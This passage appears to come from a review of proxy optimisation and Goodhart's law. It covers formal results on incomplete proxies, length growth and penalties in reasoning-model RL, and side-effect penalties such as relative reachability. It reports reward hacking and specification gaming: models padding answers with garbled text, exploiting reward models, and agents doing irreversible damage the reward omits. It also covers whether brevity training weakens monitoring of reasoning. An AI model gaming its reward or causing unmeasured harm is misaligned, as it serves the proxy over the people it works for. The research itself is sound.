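Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.07 and lowers beauty by about ten units. An optimiser that maximises only happiness will still make this trade. Similarly, if the invented school's spending ceiling rose to 400, its students would be 200 units worse off than with no school.

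The feed example can't show this, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the theorem's conditions. Lowering an attribute below zero uses up the budget again, because the square of −3 is the same as the square of 3. An optimiser would therefore leave diversity at zero even if its floor were much lower. For the theorem to apply, the constraint must keep loosening as an attribute falls, as it does in Neth's example.

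Neth also describes a case in which compactness fails. Suppose *x* and *y* can add up to at most 5, and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up a unit of *x* always allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. Optimizing a proxy that counts only *y* therefore drives *x* to its floor and maximizes true utility, however low the floor is. Optimizing a proxy that counts only *x* would still be disastrous, because it sacrifices the more valuable attribute.

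### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth accepts both theorems but doesn't think compactness explains when proxies do harm. One problem is that the condition is too weak. Suppose beauty can't fall below zero and the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, so utility is 4. Maximising happiness alone raises utility to 4.25. But if the world starts with 3 units of each, doing so lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. Compactness depends only on the utility function and the constraint, so it holds in both cases, although the proxy does harm only in the second.

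In another way the condition is too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound can satisfy it. Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1. This changes neither the ranking of states nor what the optimiser does. But every state now has a utility above 0, even one with beauty at minus a million, so the set of states with a utility of at least 0 is unbounded and compactness fails. Neth argues that a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

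The second objection is about how people use the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to show when the loss has no limit, which is impossible if utility can't go below 0. But a parent may want to know whether a league table will make the local school worse, not whether the loss is unlimited, and compactness is the wrong test for that question.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions, which apply to the actual floors. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy leaves every unmentioned attribute at its floor, so it can't reach any of these states when Minimal Balance holds. The invented school meets this condition with a ceiling of 100, because its students do best when it spends 25. With a ceiling of 25, the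 condition fails and the league table leads to the best result.

An outcome can fall short of the best possible state and still improve on the starting point. Under a condition called *Actual Balance*, full optimisation of the proxy must leave people worse off than they were at the start. The condition holds if some attribute that the proxy omits starts above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Happiness and beauty meet the condition when they start at 3 each, since no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but not when they start at 2 each.

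The same applies to a school with a ceiling of 64, where the league table eventually leaves students with a net benefit of 16. The ranking has made things worse if the school started by spending 9, which gave a net benefit of 21, but it has helped if the school started by spending 1, which gave a net benefit of 9. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a ranking harmed students simply because they were thinking of schools with different starting points.

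Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The four-attribute feed starts with a utility of 16. A feed with no diversity and 5.77 of each other attribute has a utility of 17.3, and so does one that lacks only well-being, so the condition fails for both attributes. The platform still ends at 14.1, because optimizing the proxy drives both of them to zero together. A looser condition would cover this case by requiring that every possible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their floors be worse than the start. The best such state for the feed has a utility of 14.1, which is below the starting 16.

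Neth's conditions also require less precise measurement of value. Compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks every state in the same order. Actual Balance depends only on the order, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, so neither requires deciding whether one school is twice as good as another.

Where people are willing to put numbers on utility, Neth measures the damage as *proxy loss*. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible utility minus the utility the proxy delivers, which is about 2.4 in the happiness and beauty example. If finding out and maximising what people really value would use up less utility than that, it would be worth doing. Actual proxy loss is the starting utility minus the utility the proxy delivers. It is 1.75 when happiness and beauty both start at 3, and −0.25 when both start at 2, which means the proxy helps in the second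 case.

Neth's results, like the first theorem, describe where optimisation ends up if it continues long enough, but give no estimate of how long that takes. A platform that happened to stop with 5 units of each attribute would have done perfectly with an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies, such as updating the proxy along the way, work in their model, but only under strong assumptions about what people can measure.

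### Proxies that count everything at the wrong weight

A proxy can include every attribute and still trade them off badly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with everything people value but may weight those things differently than people do. They found that every point on the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute requires lowering another, is the maximum of some such proxy, however bad that point is. In the worst case, maximizing a proxy that leaves nothing out can therefore lead to the least valuable point on the frontier.

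In the feed example, the worst frontier points have 10 units of one attribute and none of the others. A proxy that gives revenue a weight of 1 and the other three attributes a weight of 0.01 each leads to a utility of about 10.3, lower than the 14.1 from leaving two attributes out altogether. Less extreme errors do much less harm. If diversity and well-being get half their correct weight, the feed still reaches a utility of 19.0 out of a possible 20. Cross and colleagues show that such bad proxies exist, but this isn't evidence that designers are likely to choose one.

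### Paying for one of several tasks

Economists had studied a similar problem among employees decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

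In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides time between tasks and finds each extra hour harder than the last, whichever task it goes to. A bonus for one task therefore makes the others less attractive. The worker may enjoy the job up to a point, and so will do some work for a fixed wage and willingly divide those hours as the employer likes.

Suppose a building contractor will willingly work 40 hours for a fixed fee. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. Suppose the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on speed and the hours spent on detail. With a fixed fee, the contractor can spend 20 hours on each, and the job is worth 20. With a bonus for speed, the contractor spends every hour on speed, and the job is worth nothing no matter how many hours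 the contractor works. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

The result reverses if the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a bonus for test scores becomes more worthwhile because it also encourages the teaching that the tests don't measure. The employer might also give the two kinds of task to different people, so that a strong incentive for one doesn't draw time from the other.

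This model explains why an employer might deliberately keep optimisation pressure low. The other models don't cover this because their optimiser keeps optimising regardless of pay. The model also fits a puzzling pattern in business. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King let franchise owners keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchise owner has a reason to protect the restaurant's future value because they own it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

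The argument for a fixed wage assumes that workers will do some of the unmeasured work anyway. A teacher, for example, may care about students' curiosity without a bonus for it. A learning agent guided only by its reward has no other reason to do unmeasured work, so weakening the reward would make it less effective without making it more careful.

### Large errors and hard selection

A proxy can also mislead when nothing competes for resources. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a score as the goal plus an error. In their model, selecting strongly for high scores can become useless (the weak Goodhart effect) or harmful (the strong Goodhart effect), depending on how often very large errors occur.

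Suppose each option is worth between 0 and 1, and an option needs a score of at least 10 to be selected. A worthless option then needs an error of at least 10, and one worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under one power law, errors above thresholds this high exceed them by a third on average. Among the selected options, the worthless ones then score 13.3 on average and those worth 1 score 13, so a higher score indicates lower value. If the errors follow an exponential distribution instead, the average excess is the same for any threshold, and the selected options' scores are unrelated to their value, which is the weak effect.

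El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The measure underestimated how addictive the content would be, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best one scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for such a simple model of a user.

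This account explains how selection alone can do harm, and it gives a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the error has a power-law distribution, selecting the top 1 per cent is safe only if the measure's correlation with the goal is at least about 0.99995. Unlike the first theorem, though, this account doesn't show which attribute will suffer, because it treats the error as a single number.

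Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is often false when the score omits a cost, as at the invented school. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption in two cases. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection even as its correlation with the measure fades, which they call benign. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, so selection drives the goal to its minimum.

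The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when further optimisation does harm, while Majka and El-Mhamdi's later, formal definition requires the goal to fall all the way to its minimum. Further optimisation does harm in the four-attribute feed, but the feed ends at 14.1 out of 20, so it would count as strong under the first definition and only as weak under the second.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong effects are plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because an error in the score that nobody can describe is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder result. This goes further than the theorems, which show that the outcome depends on the shape of the error. Not knowing that shape is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst shape likely.

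### The geometry of reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a true reward. They made a series of proxies by blending the true reward with a second, randomly chosen reward, and trained agents on each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The figure depends on their choice of worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but it shows that optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make the true reward fall.

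The explanation is geometric. An agent's behaviour can be summed up by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each possible behaviour is a point in a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and training moves the agent's point roughly in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both rise at first, while the agent is still inside the solid. Eventually the agent reaches a face and can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face towards a higher proxy. If this new direction points away from the true reward, the true reward begins to fall. The agent has to turn again at each further face, and the true reward could start to fall after any of these turns.

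The four-attribute feed behaves much the same way, although its boundary is curved. The platform moves freely until the squares of the attributes add up to 100, then moves along that boundary as diversity and well-being decline. The proxy and the true utility point 45 degrees apart. If the proxy included three of the four attributes, the angle would be 30 degrees and the final utility would be 17.3 instead of 14.1.

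The geometry explains the sudden turn, which the first theorem doesn't address because it covers only the final state. It also explains why a proxy closer to the true reward is less likely to cause a fall, even if neither reward omits anything. Karwowski and colleagues used it to derive a rule for when to stop training. Given a correct upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, the rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world.

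## Language models rewarded only for right answers

Many developers train language models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and every token takes time and money to produce, but the reward includes neither. Answers have often become much longer during this kind of training, and the resulting models can use thousands of tokens on trivial questions. This omission explains only part of the increase, since some of the extra reasoning makes answers more accurate and some probably comes from a flaw in a popular training algorithm.

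### A reward of 1 or 0

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. In mathematics, the model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It earns a second reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Neither reward depends on length, so a right answer earns the same after 300 tokens as after 30,000.

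The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

Suppose checking an answer a second time raises its chance of being right from 95 to 96 per cent but doubles the number of tokens. The average reward rises from 0.95 to 0.96, so training favours the second check. Someone who pays by the token might not want to double the bill for one more right answer in a hundred.

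The only firm limit is a cap on answer length, which works like the invented school's spending ceiling. DeepSeek set the cap at 32,768 tokens and doubled it after step 8,200 of 10,400. During training, answers lengthened steadily, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Both length and accuracy jumped when the cap was raised.

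### Wasted tokens on easy questions

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model of the same name uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones but still sometimes reasons too much about simple questions. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) counted how many times models solved the same problem within one response. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, contained 13 solutions. That model gave two to four solutions in 76 to 80 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59 to 63 per cent. Both tended to give more solutions on easier sets of questions.

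*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared models tuned for long reasoning with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions used 10 to 24 times as many tokens, and in one pair the reasoning version was less accurate on easy questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, with a high reasoning budget, used 2,400 tokens when asked for the largest of five numbers. It found the answer almost at once and then kept checking it.

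Some models learned to reason by imitating another model's long answers, so a 1-or-0 reward did not directly produce all of this waste. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a model to add 1 and 1. The model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and its answer filled more than a page.

To measure the waste, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning off at different points and tests how often the model answers correctly from each. It counts any tokens after the earliest point with the highest accuracy as redundant. This measure is a little harsh, because the model can't detect when it has reached that point, and a check that finds no mistake may still have been worthwhile.

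### Whether the missing cost makes answers longer

If the extra tokens are waste, penalising length in the reward should shorten answers without making them less accurate. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, compares training with and without a length penalty. The two runs reached similar rewards, but the penalty made answers much shorter on average, so most of the extra length in the unpenalised run added almost nothing to the reward.

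*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an even clearer case of neglect. In one experiment, the rules didn't require the model to stop after its answer, and it learned to add endless garbled text. The answers grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the growth stopped when only properly finished answers could earn a reward. The garbled text earned the model nothing, although Tang and colleagues describe the model as exploiting a loose rule.

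They also tracked simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, and found that its answers kept getting longer. When all the answers to a question are right, they earn the same reward, so GRPO favours none of them. The extra length probably carried over from training on harder questions. In another experiment, raising the cap from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but raised the reward only slightly.

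Training doesn't always make answers longer. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents, and the reward rose with no noticeable increase in answer length. The paper suggests that ranking may not need extensive reasoning.

When Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models without a length penalty, the models' answers to two sets of mathematics problems became shorter. The researchers suggest this happened because the models had previously been trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1, or because the training questions were too easy. So a reward that ignores length allows long answers but doesn't by itself make answers longer.

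### Longer reasoning that improves accuracy

The simplest explanation for the growth is that longer reasoning helps. Tang and colleagues trained one model to work at three levels of effort, which users select in their instructions to the model. The table shows its accuracy on AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
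| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Moving from low to medium effort adds about 5,700 tokens and raises accuracy on AIME by 22 percentage points. Moving from medium to high adds about 12,700 tokens but raises accuracy by only 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on HMMT. Most users would probably want the first increase in effort, but many would not find the second worth the extra tokens. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours both increases because it leaves out the number of tokens used.

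The two explanations can both hold. Training makes answers longer because the extra length improves accuracy, and since the reward doesn't count tokens, answers keep growing even when the gains are no longer worth the added length.

Neither explains why a model would write so much that it becomes less accurate, since a reward for right answers should discourage that. Yet *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

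### How averaging over length favours long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in GRPO's arithmetic. GRPO first calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. It then spreads the advantage evenly over the answer's tokens:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

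push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and two are right. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Training divides the advantage by the answer's length, so each token gets a push of −0.01 in the short wrong answer and −0.001 in the long one. Because the penalty per token is weaker in longer answers, the model's wrong answers tend to become longer over many questions.

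The flaw has the opposite effect on right answers, making them shorter, because a right answer with 100 tokens gets ten times as much reinforcement per token as one with 1,000.

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They tested it on a small model with mathematics questions and a 1-or-0 reward. Answers still grew longer as the reward rose, so the flaw wasn't the only cause of the growth. But with ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, and the correction largely prevented this. It also made wrong answers much shorter on test questions. Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source versions of an older algorithm, PPO, and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it.

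*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account. It found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

However, Tang and colleagues found the opposite. Dividing by length kept answer length constant, while summing the updates over all tokens made answers much longer. They argue that summing reinforces long right answers more. But it also penalizes long wrong answers more, so it should favour length only if longer answers are right more often. The two teams used models of very different sizes and different versions of the algorithm, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

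### When the reward favours length

Many requests, such as requests for advice, have no single right answer. For these, developers use a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of answers. If the model has learned to favour long answers, it rewards length even though length is a drawback.

DeepSeek tried to keep its reward model for helpfulness from favoring longer answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it chose 66,000 training pairs so that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the whole set. The reward model judged only the final reply, not the reasoning before it. Length is a cost in both parts, but a system like this can leave it out of the score for the reasoning and reward it in the reply. DeepSeek also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the language model could learn to exploit them if it trained on them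 for longer.

Some researchers have rewarded length on purpose, hoping to encourage deeper reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of doing this. All made answers longer, but all except one seemed to make the model perform significantly worse. As answers grew longer, the model also finished fewer of them.

### Length penalties and token budgets

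The most direct way to put the missing cost back is to subtract a fixed amount for each token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the formula as

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is right

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

The penalty weight γ is the amount subtracted from the score for each token. If γ is 0.0001, a right answer scores 0.9 with 1,000 tokens and 0.5 with 5,000.

The developers of Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model, used a relative penalty. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains, it rewards an answer for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem. The length term is

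0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length term runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. Right answers receive the whole term, but wrong answers receive it only when it is negative, so the model can't earn a bonus for a short wrong answer.

Arora and Zanette also compare answers to the same question, but they penalise only right answers:

reward = 1 − α × *S*((length − average) / standard deviation)

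The average and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the right answers, and *S* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. If the penalty weight α is 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0, so a right answer earns more however long it is.

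With α at 0.1, this penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a set of competition problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1 per cent. With α at 0.2, answers on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent. The savings were greatest on easy questions. Compared with the same training without a penalty, setting α to 0.2 saved 77 per cent of tokens on simple school problems but only 22 per cent on AIME. This is partly because, in the formula, an extra 100 tokens is a large deviation if the lengths of right answers usually differ by 100 tokens, but a small one if they differ by 5,000.

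Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a token budget in the model's instructions and trained it to keep to the budget as well as to answer correctly. At equal reasoning lengths, their 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which largely follows their method, gives the reward as

reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

If the target is 2,000 tokens and α is 0.0001, answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens both lose 0.1, so this version encourages the model to pad answers it could finish early. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with an exact target for about 300 steps, then treating the target as a maximum for about 100 more to shorten answers where possible. With either method, someone has to choose the target, and users may not know in advance how hard their question is.

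### When the penalty is too strong

A fixed penalty per token can make hard questions not worth working through. With γ at 0.0001, a right answer that needs 12,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.2, which is less than the reward for a wrong answer, so the model would do better to guess immediately. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) similarly warns that too large a penalty weight can push the reward for a long right answer towards zero.

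Arora and Zanette's formula avoids this, but it can still sacrifice accuracy. Suppose that short reasoning gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and long reasoning 95 per cent, and that the lengths are one standard deviation below and above the average. The average rewards are then:

| Penalty weight α | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 0.811 |

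Training with the smaller weight favours long reasoning, while training with the larger one favours short reasoning and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. The larger weight would suit someone who needs quick answers that take little computation, but not someone checking a calculation for a bridge.

Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where a model can learn to give a short right answer to every question. Real models can't always do that. In their experiments, a penalty weight of α = 0.4 reduced accuracy more than lower weights did, probably because answers became shorter too quickly for the model to adapt.

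GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make even a small penalty too strong. If all the answers to a question are right, their rewards differ only because of their length. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their average is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer's advantage is

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.7

The penalty weight cancels out, so a tiny α pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, and they left it out of their method.

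*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes how the length penalty can outweigh the reward for being right once answers exceed a certain length. Accuracy then gradually declines as training collapses.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Several methods published in 2026 penalise length less on hard questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* multiplies the penalty for a right answer by the share of attempts that were right, raised to a chosen power. If the power is 1, a question the model solves nine times in ten has nine times the penalty of one it solves once in ten. *Intern-S2-Preview* applies its penalty only to questions where a large enough share of the answers are right. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* shortens answers to easy questions and lengthens answers to hard ones, and reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO.

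Tang and colleagues shortened answers without adding a penalty to the reward. Partway through training, they had the model write several answers to each question and selected the shortest right one. They then had the model remove any steps it judged redundant, and trained the original base model on the results. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2 to 88.1 per cent. On AIME problems that their model and four others all solved, theirs used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others.

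The number of tokens is also only a proxy for waste. *Know When to Stop* (2026) points out that a length penalty treats necessary reasoning and needless repetition alike. Its method instead penalises reasoning in which the model's answer drifts. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalised particular words that tend to go with overthinking. In one small model, this shortened answers by about 9 per cent on average and raised average accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

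Some researchers also worry that training a model to reason briefly could make its written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested a hard cap on length, a target length in the instructions and Kimi's relative penalty, and found that such training does not always have this effect.

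## The broken vase and the penalty for making states unreachable

A length penalty is easy to write because a developer who wants shorter answers knows what to count. The designer of a household robot can't know everything it might damage, so some researchers have tried to penalise damage in general by measuring how many situations an agent can no longer bring about. In small test worlds, the best versions of this penalty protect things that the reward leaves out. Other versions fail, or make the agent do new kinds of harm.

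### A vase on the shortest path

The standard example, a robot that breaks a vase to save time, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path if that gives even a tiny advantage.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In this one, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. The agent can also take a slightly longer route and push the box to the right, where it could still move it back.

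Leike and colleagues also gave the test a *performance function*, a second score that the agent never sees. It equals the reward minus 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this test, gives the totals for the two routes:

| Route | Reward | Performance |
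|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

The agent gains 2 points by doing 10 points' worth of damage. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. With both algorithms, the agents learned to collect a high reward without taking into account whether they could move the box back.

Leike and colleagues deliberately judged the agent on a score it couldn't see, because real designers also leave things out of the reward. They suggested that an agent could still pass if it had a general preference for reversible actions, or if people gave it feedback in other settings.

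### Why designers can't list every vase

A designer worried about the vase can subtract points for breaking it. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) takes this approach to the box world, with a penalty of 1 for a box in a corner and ½ for a box against a single wall. Even this simple rule needs a definition of a corner that covers four arrangements of walls, and it protects only the box.

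Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot in a real room could cause many kinds of harm besides breaking a vase. It might short-circuit an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not think of every possibility. Leike and colleagues call lists of such harms labour-intensive and brittle.

A general penalty might work for two reasons. Different jobs tend to have similar side effects, so a cleaning robot and a painting robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. People have also arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better, and the amount of change is a rough proxy for harm.

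### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a general penalty with much more powerful machines in mind. A very powerful AI that had to filter spam, for example, might shut down the internet. They suggested giving it the objective

U = u − μR

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ is the penalty weight. They keep *u* within a fixed limit so that success can't make up for an enormous impact. If *u* runs from 0 to 100 and μ is 10, any plan with an impact above 10 scores less than doing nothing.

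To measure *R*, they compare the world with the AI to a world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. They would describe both worlds with millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to care about these facts, because the hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

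One difficulty is that small actions can have large consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to an unpredictable voter, who then swings a very close election partly because of them. They don't want this to count as a high impact, so they compare the probabilities the AI would assign to different outcomes in advance.

A low-impact AI would also refuse to help deflect an asteroid. One proposed solution is to use two AIs, each of which acts as if the other were switched off. One calculates a laser's horizontal aim and the other its vertical aim. Each AI expects the laser to miss, so it can give the right answer without expecting to change much.

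The paper doesn't test any of this in experiments. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna credited the paper with introducing the comparison between acting and doing nothing, which later penalties also use.

### A penalty measured from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the penalty into parts that they could test separately. At each step, the agent receives

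total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The penalty compares the actual state of the world with a *baseline* state. The *deviation measure* turns the difference into a number, and β is the penalty weight.

The weight on the penalty allows an agent to do some irreversible things but not others. Suppose the penalty for breaking an object is 10 points. The agent will walk around a vase if the detour loses it only 2 points, but it will still break eggs for an omelette worth 50. A strict ban on irreversible actions would also save the vase, but it would make the omelette impossible.

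Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

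The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, which depends on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. If the quickest route from state *x* to state *y* takes *N* steps, then in a world without chance events the reachability of *y* is

R(*x*; *y*) = γᴺ

and unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. If the discount factor γ is 1, reachability is 1 when the agent can get there at all and 0 when it can't. If γ is below 1, slower routes count for less. With γ at 0.99, an agent that would need 50 steps to mend a vase has a reachability of about 0.61 for the intact vase. It therefore pays a penalty for breaking even a vase that it could repair.

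A weakness of the unreachability penalty is that it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Once an agent has done one thing it can't undo, it can never return to the baseline, so the penalty is already at its maximum of 1.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead. It checks every possible state of the world and measures how much harder each one has become to reach:

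deviation = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

Their worked example has two vases, A and B, which an agent can break but not repair. There are four possible states. The table shows which of them the agent can reach, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| State to reach | From both intact | From only A broken | From both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
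| Only A broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline has both vases intact, breaking A makes two of the four states unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the deviation is 0.75. An agent that has already broken one vase therefore still has a reason to avoid breaking the other.

The formula also penalizes an agent for replacing one loss with another. Suppose vase B would have broken if the agent had done nothing, but the agent saves it and breaks A. The agent can reach two states in either case, so a penalty based only on the number of reachable states would be zero. Relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only B is broken. The new state that the agent can reach instead does not reduce the deviation.

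However, relative reachability becomes much less sensitive as the damage grows. In a world with many such vases, each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so breaking *k* vases gives a deviation of 1 − (½)ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25, but the eleventh through the hundredth together add less than 0.001.

### Three bad incentives

A penalty can give an agent reasons to do things it would never have done otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues identified three such problems and traced each to a part of the penalty's design.

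*Interference* means stopping changes that the agent didn't cause. In their example, an agent crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, no one can bring it back. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for this loss as if it had destroyed the sushi itself, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, freezing everything the proxy leaves out is a remedy, but a robot that froze everything in a restaurant would stop people from eating. The inaction baseline solves the interference problem because the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

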